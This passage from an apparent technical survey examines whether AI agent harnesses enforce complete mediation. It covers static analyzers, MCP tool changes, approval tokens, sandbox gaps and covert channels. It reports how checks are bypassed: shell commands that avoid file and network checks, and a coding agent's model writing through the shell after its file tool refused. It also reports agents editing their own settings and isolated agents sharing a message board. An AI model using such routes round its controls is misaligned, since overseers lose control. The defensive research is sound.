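Four tools from 2026 apply static analysis to agents. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues) maps the connections between an agent's prompts, tools and memory. AgentSecGraph, from *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui), gathers evidence about each sensitive operation, including any visible guard. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao) describes a fast scanner for agent code and configuration files. ClawAudit, from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues), examines the source code of OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

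In the table, precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real flaws that the tool finds.

| | AgentFlow | AgentSecGraph | Agent Audit | ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Prompts and instructions | Tool parameters and other outside input | Function parameters, model responses, web requests | Mostly variables whose names suggest outside input |
| Sinks | Tools that send data, use files, query databases or run code | Commands, files, networks, browsers, databases, credentials, external tools | Code execution, commands, database queries | Prompts, memory, commands, files, network requests, logs, request handlers |
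| Corpus | 5,399 Python projects | 67 repositories, mostly Python | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | 446 security advisories for OpenClaw |
| Precision | 73 of 100 sampled reports | Not measured | 40 of 46 reports | 6 of 50 sampled reports |
| Recall | Not measured; 9 risks among 100 agents without a report | Not measured | 40 of 42 flaws | 67% and 75% of later advisories, for two versions |

None of the four tests the full path condition. AgentFlow comes closest to solving the call-graph problem. A developer may register a tool in one place and leave the framework to call it from another (Hou, Wang and colleagues, *When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026). A workflow step or a handoff between agents can also start code without a direct call. AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks. In its main example, a research agent can hand over to a second agent whose email tool requires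 approval. AgentFlow's graph shows the approval as a node between the second agent and the tool.

AgentFlow reports a tool when a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can reach the tool, and the agent's data can enter the tool's arguments. It found such routes in 238 projects. However, its query does not check whether a route goes through an approval node, so a reported tool may still have a policy check. A query for mediation could remove all the approval nodes and find which sensitive tools an agent can still reach. This would not show whether each approval covers the exact arguments, because the node records only that the developer declared a policy.

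In 25 of AgentFlow's 27 false positives, the flow was real, but AgentFlow overestimated the danger of the operation it led to, such as a read-only database query. AgentFlow missed risks mainly in custom command wrappers and in tools that the agent program attached at runtime.

AgentSecGraph handles guards directly. In one example, three tools run the same kind of command. The first passes on the agent's input, the second overwrites it with a constant, and the third checks it against a list of allowed values. AgentSecGraph distinguishes these tools, which a search for dangerous operations treats alike.

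AgentSecGraph listed 23,866 sensitive operations across the corpus and found a possible guard for 12.9% of them. The share was 51% for deleting files and 1.4% for calling external tools. The remaining operations may still have checks, because AgentSecGraph's analysis is local and can overlook a guard in another function. A guard that it does find may also be ineffective. Cui separately reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one awaited disclosure, and 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities.

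Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it could not connect line 9 to the transfer on line 6 in the second version of the agent. It also gives some safety checks too much weight. A finding inside a tool function starts with a confidence of 0.90, and a recognised check multiplies this by 0.20. The result, 0.18, is below the 0.30 threshold for showing a finding. One recognised check is `isinstance`, which can test whether a value is text, but an attacker's account number would pass that test.

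Its high recall is also weak evidence of how well it finds paths to sinks. Its developers assembled the benchmark themselves, and of the 42 flaws in it, 12 were exposed credentials and 10 were faulty MCP configurations. The general-purpose scanner Semgrep found only 10 of the 42 flaws but raised no false alarms.

ClawAudit comes closest to checking for complete mediation. Many of its rules look for a dangerous operation in a function that contains no matching guard. The researchers wrote one version of the rules for Semgrep and another for CodeQL, which runs queries over a program's structure. They based the rules on 229 advisories and tested them on 217 later ones, where recall rose from 22% to 67% with Semgrep and from 14% to 75% with CodeQL.

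This measure of recall is generous, because a flaw counted as found if a rule flagged anything in a file that the eventual fix changed. A guard anywhere in the function can also satisfy a rule, even if it runs after the operation or examines a different object. Hou and colleagues, whose tool looks for agents that may loop forever, apply a stricter test to loop limits, which must cover the repeated path rather than just appear nearby. A proof of mediation likewise has to show that a policy check covers every path to the action.

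On OpenClaw's current code, the two versions of ClawAudit produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. In a sample of 25 from each, three were correct. Many false alarms arose because a variable's name suggested outside input when its value was trustworthy, or because the guard was in a separate helper function. Some flaws have no visible pattern, such as a list of forbidden addresses that lacks one entry, which looks the same as correct code. ClawAudit found at most half of the advisories of this kind.

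### Verifying a generated workflow

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2026), Erik Meijer proposes analysing a much smaller program. The model writes a complete workflow before any tool runs, instead of choosing one tool call at a time. The workflow uses named placeholders for results that do not exist yet. A verifier checks it against a policy, and the system runs the workflow only if it passes.

The invoice assistant's workflow might read the latest invoice, look up Acme, check the payment and send it. The verifier can apply the path condition to these few steps. It can also reject a workflow that takes the account number from the invoice, because the placeholders show where each argument comes from. As in CaMeL, the invoice's text cannot add steps to the program. CaMeLoT also checks such programs before they run.

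The proposal avoids most of the call-graph problem if the workflow language has no way to look up functions by a computed name or to run new code. But the harness around the workflow is still an ordinary program, so someone has to show that it runs only verified workflows, that each tool does no more than described, and that no other part of the harness contacts the bank. The proposal also shares CaMeL's difficulty with tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance.

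### Why finding flaws is easier than proving there are none

A bug-finding tool can be useful even if it misses some flaws, but a proof of complete mediation requires that it miss none. AgentFlow had flagged none of the 100 agents in its second sample, but nine of them had a risk.

The call graph is the main obstacle. In Python and TypeScript, several ordinary features conceal calls from an analysis:

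- A program can choose a function through a table or an object's field, using a name that it computes while running.
- Python decorators such as `@tool` can replace a function with a different one.
- A program can load a module whose name comes from a configuration file.
- Code elsewhere can assign a new function to an existing name, and could replace `allowed` with a function that always returns true.
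- `eval` and similar functions run text as code.

Agent frameworks use callbacks, functions that a developer registers for the framework to call later. The framework may call one when an LLM response arrives, a tool fails or a workflow moves to its next step. These functions seem to have no caller unless the analysis includes a model of the framework. That model goes out of date when the framework changes, and no analysis of the original program covers tools added later.

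A sound analysis must assume that an unresolved call can reach any function that might fit. Suppose a harness has 30 places that call a function chosen at run time, and 5 functions that cause consequential actions. That gives 150 combinations. If only the main dispatcher calls those 5 functions, and it checks every call, the other 145 combinations produce false alarms. A developer can reduce the false alarms by proving what each dispatch table may contain, but a wrong assumption would hide a real path to one of those functions.

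The kernel analysis gives some idea of the work involved. It raised over 500 alarms for a handful of serious problems, even though most calls in the kernel's language are easier to resolve. Computing time is also a limit, even for queries that do not attempt a proof. When ClawAudit ran CodeQL's 104 standard security queries on OpenClaw's 16,433 files, 21 queries, including the one for command injection, did not finish within four hours each.

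An analysis cannot reduce the false alarms from `eval` unless it can limit what the evaluated text contains. Otherwise, it must treat the text as able to call the bank or replace the check. An agent that runs model-written Python inside its own process would therefore fail every sound analysis, however carefully its dispatcher was written.

It is more realistic to change the program so that there is less to prove. The developer can ban features such as `eval`, put the bank credentials and `bank.transfer` in one short module, and place the check directly before the transfer. An analysis then has to verify the few paths inside that module and show that no other code can access its contents. The second part is difficult in Python because any library in the same process can import the module's internal functions or read its credentials.

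## Tools, code and permissions that change while the agent runs

A developer who puts the check and the bank credentials in one small module may be able to verify the code as it exists then. If the invoice assistant later connects to an MCP server with its own payment tool, the proof does not cover that tool.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds that four can change their tools during a session. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, rebuilds its tool set for every model request, so it picks up any change in the connected MCP servers. Gemini CLI can run a separate program that returns a list of new tools, and Cline and OpenCode can gain tools from MCP servers while they run. Of the other nine agents, six fix all their tools at the start, SWE-agent and OpenHands choose tools from a configuration file and keep them for the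 whole attempt, and Prometheus gives each stage of its workflow a fixed subset.

What an agent's tools can do may change even when the list of tools stays the same. For example, mini-swe-agent, one of the six, has a single tool that runs shell commands, so it can run a program it has just written. Existing tools also change between versions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which draws on 515 MCP servers, sorts these changes into 18 patterns, from a reworded description to a new implementation.

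### Which obligation each change breaks

The proof for a run-time monitor needs interception, containment, identity and integrity. Each kind of change threatens a particular one of them:

| Change | Example | Obligation broken |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool outside the monitor | A plugin adds `pay`, and the harness runs it unchecked | Interception |
| A new argument | `send_money` gains a `currency` argument, but the monitor still counts every amount as euros | Containment |
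| New behaviour behind the same definition | The bank's server starts to add a fee | Containment |
| New arguments after the check | Another process swaps the account number | Identity |
| A second use of one approval | A retry routine sends the payment again | Identity |
| New permissions or settings | The agent switches off the spending limit | Integrity |

Permissions can change by design. Codex CLI has a tool that lets the model ask for more access to the computer during a session. This is compatible with integrity as long as something outside the agent's control decides whether to grant the request.

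### Denying tools that the monitor does not know

A proof about a fixed tool set makes a closed-world assumption, which is that no tools exist except those on the list. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, turns this assumption into a check against a registry, a finite list of tools and their arguments:

```
for a call to tool n with arguments A:
    reject if n is not in the registry
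    reject if A contains an argument that n does not declare
    reject if A lacks a required argument
    reject if a value in A has the wrong type
    otherwise pass the call to the policy check
```

Iyer argues that this step must come before the policy check. The check reads a tool's risk level and authorisation rule from the registry, so it has no rule to apply to an unknown tool. If the harness runs every call that the check does not explicitly reject, the unknown tool runs, which is how the second version of the small Python agent let `pay` through. The argument depends on this permissive default, because a harness that runs only the calls the check explicitly allows already denies unknown tools.

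Iyer used prompts designed to make models make up tool calls, which produced 322 invalid calls from ten models. A policy check alone let all of them through, and the registry check rejected all of them. A call to a tool that does not exist would usually fail anyway. The dangerous case for a proof of mediation is a tool that the harness can run but the monitor has no record of.

Somebody therefore has to approve the list of tools in the registry. If a harness copied every newly discovered tool into it, the check would never reject a tool that the harness could run. The registry also has to identify each tool by both server and name, because two MCP servers can offer tools with the same name.

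### Rechecking a tool when its definition changes

Denying new tools and new versions of existing tools is safe but leaves the agent unable to use them. The harness can instead suspend a tool when it changes and ask for approval again.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define the property that such a recheck should maintain. An MCP tool's definition consists of its name, its description and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. Tool integrity requires that:

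```
for every run and every step i that calls a tool t:
    definition of t at step i = definition of t at approval
```

Acharya and Gupta prove that a monitor can decide whether every tool called during a run still has its approved definition in time O(|τ|·|T|), where |τ| is the length of the run and |T| is the number of tools. In their proof, the monitor stores a hash of each tool's definition at approval, then hashes the current definition before each call and compares the two. The hash function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two definitions with the same hash. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented their framework.

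*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts a hash of the agent's complete tool configuration into a digital certificate, so the certificate no longer matches the configuration once a tool has been added or altered.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight common MCP products and could determine how six of them respond when a tool's schema changes to accept more inputs. None of the six asked the user to approve the tool again.

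Frequent requests are one reason not to ask. Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and counted how often each rule would require a new approval for an existing tool:

| Rule for asking again | Requests |
|---|---|
| The definition changed in any way | 2,004 |
| The schema changed in any way | 1,197 |
| The new schema may allow something new | 645 |
| Some old calls no longer work | 617 |

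The last rule tests compatibility, so it misses changes that keep old calls working but let the agent do something new. In one release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, the tool `execute_command` gained an argument named `shell`. Every old call still worked, but the agent could now choose which program interpreted the command, so a policy written for one interpreter no longer determined what would run. The compatibility rule accepted 412 changes that widened a schema without flagging them. At least 76 changes added or widened an argument that can affect the target, the destination or the way an action runs, though most of these came from a few servers.

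The third rule, which Ameur and colleagues propose, keeps an approval only if

```
values(new schema) ⊆ values(old schema)
```

Here `values` is the set of argument combinations that a call can have, with defaults filled in for missing arguments. A series of accepted updates can never widen the original approval, because each set lies inside the one before. The proof assistant Coq has checked this argument, but not the software that compares two schemas. In a synthetic test, an earlier version of the rule accepted 27 of 330 widening changes. Most of the 27 removed a required or defaulted argument. The corrected version accepted none of the 330.

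The rule ignores changes to tool descriptions, which account for 807 of the 2,004 requests under the strictest rule. A new description can mislead the model, but that doesn't affect a proof that holds whatever the model proposes. The risk is that a server could change its code in the same release, and the rule would accept that change too.

### A ceiling that later changes cannot raise

The third approach limits effects instead of tools. In the model of Zhang and Zhang, the user's grant fixes a set of effects B, the ceiling, before the agent starts. The agent's permissions can then vary during the run. Whenever the system proposes a new set of permissions, the monitor keeps only the part below the ceiling:

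```
active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B
```

It allows an action only if the verified request lies within the active permissions. This gives a chain for every allowed action:

```
actual effects ⊆ verified request ⊆ active permissions ⊆ B
```

For the invoice assistant, B might contain reading email and paying suppliers in the address book. The assistant could adopt a new payment tool and use it for those suppliers, but no new tool could give it permission to delete email. Permissions can shrink at any time but can grow only under conditions set in the grant, such as a record of successful tasks. Because the agent may be able to produce that record itself, such evidence can never raise B; only a new grant from the user can. B also limits any sub-agent, much as a parent program's type restricts sub-agents in ELBA.

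A grant also lists the kinds of change after which it stays valid. After any other kind, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the agent's effects would remain below the ceiling. A switch to another model provider might be one such change. Another is a coding agent's move from testing a patch to publishing it. The agent's tools and code are the same in both phases, so comparing hashes would not detect the move.

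Containment is the first obligation in the chain, so the monitor has to refuse a new tool until it has a reliable upper bound on the tool's effects. The ceiling is also hard to choose, because a high one permits more harm and a low one interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often either problem occurs.

### Different behaviour behind the same definition

A tool's code can change while its name, description and schema stay the same. None of the three approaches detects this, because the tool is still in the registry, its hash still matches, and the monitor calculates the same request as before. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that their theorem covers only the tool's definition, and Ameur and colleagues found that such a change defeated every rule they tested.

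In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that a tool's behavior can differ between ordinary releases even when its definition stays the same. Two versions of DBHub, a database server, offered the same definition and ran in read-only mode, but the older one changed the database in response to a call that the newer one rejected. An agent that approved the newer version and then reached the older one after a rollback would see the same definition.

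The harness can at least hash the program file of a local tool. A remote server shows its clients only definitions and results, so they cannot tell which code produced a result. The server's version number does not reliably identify the code either. *ProbeID* (2026) recorded responses from tools on 16 MCP servers and later repeated the same requests. In ten rounds between 22 and 77 days after the first recording, the same seven tools gave different responses, although every server reported the same version throughout.

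Repeated requests like these can reveal a change, but they test only the recorded inputs. *ProbeID*'s check refused three of seven changes. Of the four it accepted, three had only one recorded request, which was too few to set a useful threshold. A malicious server could also answer the recorded requests correctly and misbehave on others.

A signature establishes who published a program, not what it does, so signatures do not solve the problem, as Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) stress. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* instead limits the data that a tool receives. Each call runs in temporary copies of the tool, and each copy gets only the data that its destination may see. The paper proves a form of noninterference for any signed tool, assuming that the copies start without user data and cannot escape their isolation. This protects secrets even if the tool's code is hostile, but it does not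 restrict harmful commands to a permitted destination, so a payment tool could still send the wrong amount to the bank.

### Binding the check to the call that runs

Even a correct check does not protect against a call that changes after approval. The method in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* writes the approved tool name and arguments in a standard form and computes their SHA-256 hash. It repeats the calculation immediately before execution and refuses the call if the hash differs, which catches changes such as a swapped account number.

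A hash of a tool call's name and arguments does not cover the code that will interpret the call. Kim and Kang tested this gap with a made-up tool whose recipient argument was optional. A model left it out, which meant a safe default according to the tool's description. While the call waited for permission, an update changed the default. In all 12 such trials, the harness sent the original arguments and the new default took effect, even though the hash would still have matched.

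If a call to GitHub's MCP server creates a repository and gives only its name, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. Rolling the server back from 1.4 to 1.3 between approval and execution would therefore make the approved call create a public repository instead of a private one.

Kim and Kang's solution binds each call to a specific version of the tool. When the model produces a call, the harness records that version and, optionally, one approved successor. Later decisions can remove a version from this record but cannot add one. The successor may run only after the original has retired and all its unfinished calls have been resolved, and only with a certificate that its effects, for the call's arguments, stay within what the original approval allowed. A final guard checks the version's identity just before the call takes effect.

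This method was compared with simpler rules on six calls that were waiting during an update. For three of those calls, the new version would have made something public that the user expected to be private.

| Rule | Safe calls completed, of 3 | Unsafe calls completed, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original version | 0 | 0 |
| Approve the new version for all calls | 3 | 3 |
| Certify the new version for each call | 3 | 0 |

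The certificates depend on summaries of what each tool's source code can do, and people have to review their templates. Templates for four tools handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes, and the other three releases needed a reviewer. The method also assumes that every call goes through registered versions and that the guard controls the only route to the effect. Someone who uses another company's server cannot install the guard there.

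A person's approval must also be tied to the specific call they approved. Wang (2026) reports in *Approval Laundering* that a coding agent's harness can run something other than what the person approved, even without an attack. In Wang's defence, a separate component uses a secret key to compute a token that covers the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope of the approval and its expiry time. The component refuses the call if any of these does not match at execution, so a sub-agent cannot use its parent's approval. The component must also mark each approval as used, as *Agenra* does, so that one approval cannot authorise a second payment.

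The token cannot stop an approved command from starting another program with further effects, even if every field matches. The harness has run the approved call, so identity holds, but containment fails.

### A benchmark for MCP-style runtimes

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tests whether a harness keeps such bindings when it runs tools. The benchmark is built around eight invariants:

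1. A tool's description gives it no authority.
2. An approval has no effect without a matching permission.
3. The runtime itself works out which resource a call will reach.
4. A permission belongs to a particular caller.
5. A permission covers particular tools and resources, and it can expire.
6. Data labels restrict explicit transfers from one tool to another.
7. Each refusal leaves a record of that attempt.
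8. An approval applies to one request and works only once.

Liu wrote two independent controllers that enforce all eight. One, HCP, is a central runtime that tracks tasks and data, and the other is a gateway with an access-control list. A script then ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. With no checks on execution, all 18 attacks succeeded. Ordinary connection controls, with an operator who accepted every approval request, let 11 through. Both full controllers stopped all 18 attacks and let all 25 workflows finish.

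To find out which checks mattered, Liu removed 16 mechanisms from HCP one at a time. Without the permission check, six more attacks succeeded. Removing either the link between an approval and its exact request or the expiry time had no effect on the 18 attacks. Separate tests exposed both gaps, so blocking all 18 attacks would not have shown that these two checks worked.

Another experiment used three live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. The permissions covered only the changes that the benchmark's own solution makes, and any other change counted as an out-of-grant write. Without a controller, the agents carried out 57 out-of-grant writes. The access-control list denied all 98 attempted in its runs, and HCP denied all 93 attempted in its runs. The totals differ because the models made different calls in each set of runs.

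No model pursued the attacker's goal in any run that reached a clear result, so these writes were not successful attacks. Some may have been reasonable ways to do the task. Without an attack, agents with no controller completed 68 of 69 tasks, compared with 60 of 68 under the access-control list and 59 of 67 under HCP. Exact permissions stopped unplanned changes but also made the agents somewhat less useful.

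Liu does not claim complete mediation. The controllers check only the calls that reach their defined entry points, and they rely on each tool's connecting code to declare the tool's effects correctly. In HCP, that code runs in the same process as the monitor, so a malicious tool could call internal functions or change the stored permissions.

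## Side effects that the checked interface does not show

A controller can check every tool call and still miss part of what happens, because a call gives only a tool's name and its arguments. The tool may also start other programs, contact other machines or reveal something by the way it behaves. These effects fall into five kinds, which the invoice assistant's ordinary work can illustrate:

| Missed effect | Harmless example | Obligation broken |
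|---|---|---|
| A second path to the same resource | The harness checks the folder when `write_file` saves a draft, but not when a shell command saves it | Interception |
| A child process | The user approves a test run, and the test starts a second program that writes a log file | Containment |
| Behaviour that a tool's description omits | A currency converter also keeps a copy of each query | Containment |
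| A read that sends information out | The assistant opens a supplier's help page, and the supplier's server records which page it was | Containment, or interception if reads skip the check |
| A signal in a message's timing or form | Confirmations of large payments arrive later, so a supplier can guess that a person had to approve them | Containment |

Interception fails when the monitor never checks an action, as when the harness runs shell commands unchecked. A developer fixes this by moving the check to a point that every path passes through. If the harness instead checks each shell command only as "run a command", containment fails, because the monitor checks the action but misses some of its effects. To fix this, the developer has to describe the tool's effects more fully or restrict the tool to the effects that the check covers.

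The policy determines which of these effects matter. The payee rule covers only payments, so page visits and delays, which move no money, can be left out when proving it. But both must be included when proving that the user's bank balance stays private.

### File and network checks in three coding agents

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested where Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI enforce their limits. All three command-line coding agents used the same model, and each run took place in a fresh container without internet access.

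In the scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's tool calls. These runs showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model proposed. In the real-model runs, the model chose its own actions, and the researchers repeated each test five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container, because a tool's report can be wrong. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

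One experiment tested whether a harmless file could be written outside the project folder. Another tested whether a page could be fetched from an internal host, a machine on the private network. The file results below are for bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking the user.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool blocks the write | No | No | Yes |
| Harness blocks the same write from the shell | No | No | No |
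| Built-in web tool checks the host | Yes | No such tool | Yes |
| Harness blocks the shell from the host | No | No | No |
| Real-model runs that reached the host | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The checks apply to individual tools, not the whole process, so a shell command avoids them. In the other two permission modes, Codex CLI used a sandbox in the operating system's kernel and Claude Code prompted the user, and both protections worked. The gap in file writes therefore appears in these two agents once the user has turned off those protections.

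A model can find the second path without an attacker. In all five real-model runs, Gemini CLI's model used the shell to write the file its task required, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had rejected the write.

The scripted runs are better evidence for a proof of mediation, because the proof has to hold for every action a model might propose. Claude Code's model never tried to reach the internal host, but the scripted run showed that its shell could reach it. There were also few real-model runs. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, so Li and colleagues claim only that they saw no exception.

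### Sub-agents, background tasks and saved sessions

Coding agents often hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which makes its own tool calls. Li and colleagues tested sub-agents five times in each combination of the three agents and three permission modes. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

A sub-agent therefore has the same permissions as its parent. If the invoice assistant started a sub-agent just to summarise emails, the sub-agent could still pay invoices. A monitor that approved only the summary would underestimate the possible effects, and containment would fail unless the monitor also checked each of the sub-agent's calls. ELBA and LACUNA avoid this problem because the surrounding program can give a sub-agent fewer permissions than its parent.

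Separate agents can also find a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared a message board.

A child process can outlast the call that started it. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A monitor that withdraws a permission at the end of a task therefore has to confirm that the task's processes have ended. TACIT's types don't help here because they don't describe what an external command does after it starts.

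In bypass mode, all three agents could change their own settings files. Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in the mode that accepts file edits automatically. The experiment did not show that the harness would adopt the changes.

Li and colleagues also added a correctly formatted record to a saved session. All three agents loaded it as a message from the user, in 24 of 24 runs. If the harness gave every such message the label {user}, it would mislabel the added record, and an account number from that record would pass the payee rule's check.

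### Which defences can serve as a reference monitor

Li and colleagues also compared common defences with Anderson's three requirements. The table groups defences that received the same marks:

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Markers around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions or separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
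| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow control and dual-LLM designs | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may use | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Monitors that predict violations | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rule languages and formal policy engines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule in the prompt fails because the model may ignore it, and injected text in the same input can override it. Nobody can verify in advance that the model will follow the rule, since its effect depends on a neural network.

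The marks for the other defences describe what a design can achieve, and a particular installation may achieve less. Hooks get a "yes" for being always invoked, but the experiments on the same three agents show that a check outside the model covers only the paths where somebody has placed it. The "yes" for being tamper-proof also depends on where the rules are kept, because the agent may be able to weaken them if they are in a settings file it can write to.

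Li and colleagues use "verifiable" more narrowly than Anderson, who wanted a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. They ask whether someone can check the policy in advance, and they rate a monitor only "partly" verifiable if its correctness depends on a model. A sandbox can therefore be rated "yes" without a proof that its code is correct.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can both use a second model to review actions. Both harnesses blocked the action in all ten simulated failures, which included empty replies and dropped connections. Blocking is the right default, but the reviewer also reads text that the agent wrote, and the tests did not cover whether such text could cause it to approve a harmful action.

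### A sandbox that missed the harness's own file tool

The coding agents' file tools had checks that the shell lacked. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026), which measures how instructions to specify and verify code affect a coding agent's work, reports the reverse. A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents away from credentials and the harness's own files. It restricted the shell and every program that the shell started, but not the agent's file-reading tool, which the harness ran outside the sandbox.

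A test before the runs had wrongly indicated that the protection worked. The sandbox blocked the test's attempts to read forbidden files through the shell and through a program that started another process. The test didn't cover the file tool, so it couldn't reveal the gap.

Hickey then looked for signs that agents had used the open path. In 278 recorded runs on one set of tasks, no agent pointed the file tool at a forbidden location. In a separate test, one agent tried to read a file in its own configuration directory. No check blocked the call, but the file did not exist. A proof of mediation concerns what agents could do, which these records of their past actions do not show.

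The repair added 132 rules for the harness's tools. A program derived these rules from the same list of paths as the sandbox's restrictions. Hickey tested the repair with a canary, a harmless file whose contents would show that a read had succeeded. The canary's contents appeared in the agent's final message without the new rules, but with them the agent reported that it could not read the file.

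Anthropic documents the same boundary for Claude Code. The optional sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, so a setting that prevents sandboxed commands from reading a file does not prevent the file-reading tool from doing so. Local MCP servers and command hooks run with the user's full access.

Some shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, and a rule that allows the command also allows the retry. An administrator can turn these retries off. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, but another setting makes it exit instead.

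To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. The operating system can then apply the same limits to the harness, its tools and their child processes. This boundary can't distinguish a payment to Acme from one to Bolt if both go to the same bank server, so something else still has to check the payee.

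### Behaviour inside MCP servers

A harness usually relies on an MCP tool's description to determine what the tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares descriptions with code in public repositories and finds mismatches, some of which involve unsafe behaviour. Mismatches may arise without malice, for example when a developer adds a feature without updating the description or never listed every effect. Whatever the motive, containment fails for a monitor that derives Req(a) from the description.

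Somebody therefore has to examine what the server does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a tool for this. Its static analysis searches source code and tool descriptions for patterns that suggest risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. Its dynamic analysis runs the server in a container, sends it test inputs and records the resulting system calls, file operations and network connections.

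They tested both parts on nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

| | Python servers flagged | JavaScript servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 |
| Dynamic analysis | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 |

The static part found nothing in the JavaScript servers because it does not support JavaScript, so the result is not evidence that static analysis in general is weak. Misleadingly, all seven servers received a risk score of zero, which looks the same as a clean result. A sound analysis would have to report "unknown" for code it cannot read, and the harness would have to treat "unknown" as a reason to deny.

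The perfect dynamic result is also weaker than it looks. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to misleading names. The monitor may have recorded activity that these servers had in common rather than the flaw in each. The collection contained no harmless servers, so the experiment can't show how often the tool would wrongly flag one.

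Dynamic analysis also reveals only what happens during the test. If a currency converter contacts its maker once a month, a short test will probably miss it. The recorded effects are then a lower bound on Eff(S, a), but containment needs an upper bound, which confinement can supply. If the converter runs without network access, nobody has to find every line of code that might use the network.

### When a read can skip the check

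Many monitors check only calls that change something. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a second language model between a customer-service agent and its tools. This verifier checks each call that would change data against the conversation and the company's policy, then either allows it or returns feedback to the agent on what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. Calls that only read data skip the verifier, which saves a model query each time. On the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the verifier checks calls to six tools, which book flights, cancel reservations, send certificates, and change a reservation's flights, passengers or baggage.

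Even with the exemption, agents that used the verifier, based on three different models, correctly handled all 24 tasks that called for a refusal in all four trials. Without the verifier, they did so on 18 to 23 tasks. But Kang and colleagues are mainly concerned with honest agents that skip a step, and the airline's tools read the company's own database.

In terms of the four obligations, an exemption is safe only under this condition:

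```
exempt a tool only if, for every call a to it and every state S,
    Eff(S, a) contains no effect that the policy covers
```

A tool's name or description cannot establish that it has no side effects. `read_email` might mark a message as read, which is harmless under the payee rule but matters under a policy that forbids changes to the mailbox. In a worse case, an older version of the database server that Kim and Kang studied changed data while it was supposedly in read-only mode.

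The policy may also restrict who can read which data. For example, an airline may require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it opens a booking. If the lookup skips the policy check, the agent can see another customer's travel plans. A later check on changes would stop unauthorized edits to the booking, but the agent would already have read it.

Even when a read can safely skip the policy check, the harness still has to label its result, because the payee rule later depends on whether an account number came from an email.

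Reads from outside services are the hardest to exempt from the policy check, because every request sends the service some information. *Silent Egress* (2026) makes the related point that safety tests examining only an agent's written answers can miss leaks, since the agent can send sensitive data out in a tool call while its answer looks harmless. The paper therefore uses network traffic as its evidence.

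A request can reveal private information even if it contains none. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied what a website can infer from the pages an agent opens in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. An agent researching a child's illness will follow different links from one researching tax. The paper lists six signals: whether a request arrives, which page it is for, the number of requests, and their order, timing and size. If an agent picks one of k links, the choice carries at most log₂ k bits, or 2 bits for four links. The order in which it opens m pages carries at most log₂(m!) bits, or about 4.6 bits for four pages.

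These small amounts add up over a long task. Across four agents and three models, Liang and colleagues reconstructed the topics of users' questions with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Four existing defences, including FIDES, lowered the score by at most 0.03.

FIDES could in principle treat each page request as a message to the website. Its rule on recipients would block the request if private data had influenced the choice of page, but an agent that had read anything private could then hardly use the web.

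The paper's remedy is to have the agent fetch a fixed number of pages without using the private context, then select the relevant ones from its local copies. This lowered the F1 score to 0.39 without extra model queries. The reduction is large, but the website can still infer part of the topic, so the remedy does not achieve noninterference.

### Signals in the timing and form of messages

An outgoing message can go to a permitted recipient, contain no recognisable secret and still reveal one. In 1973 Butler Lampson called the general difficulty the confinement problem. A program with access to secrets might signal them through covert channels, which are channels "not intended for information transfer at all".

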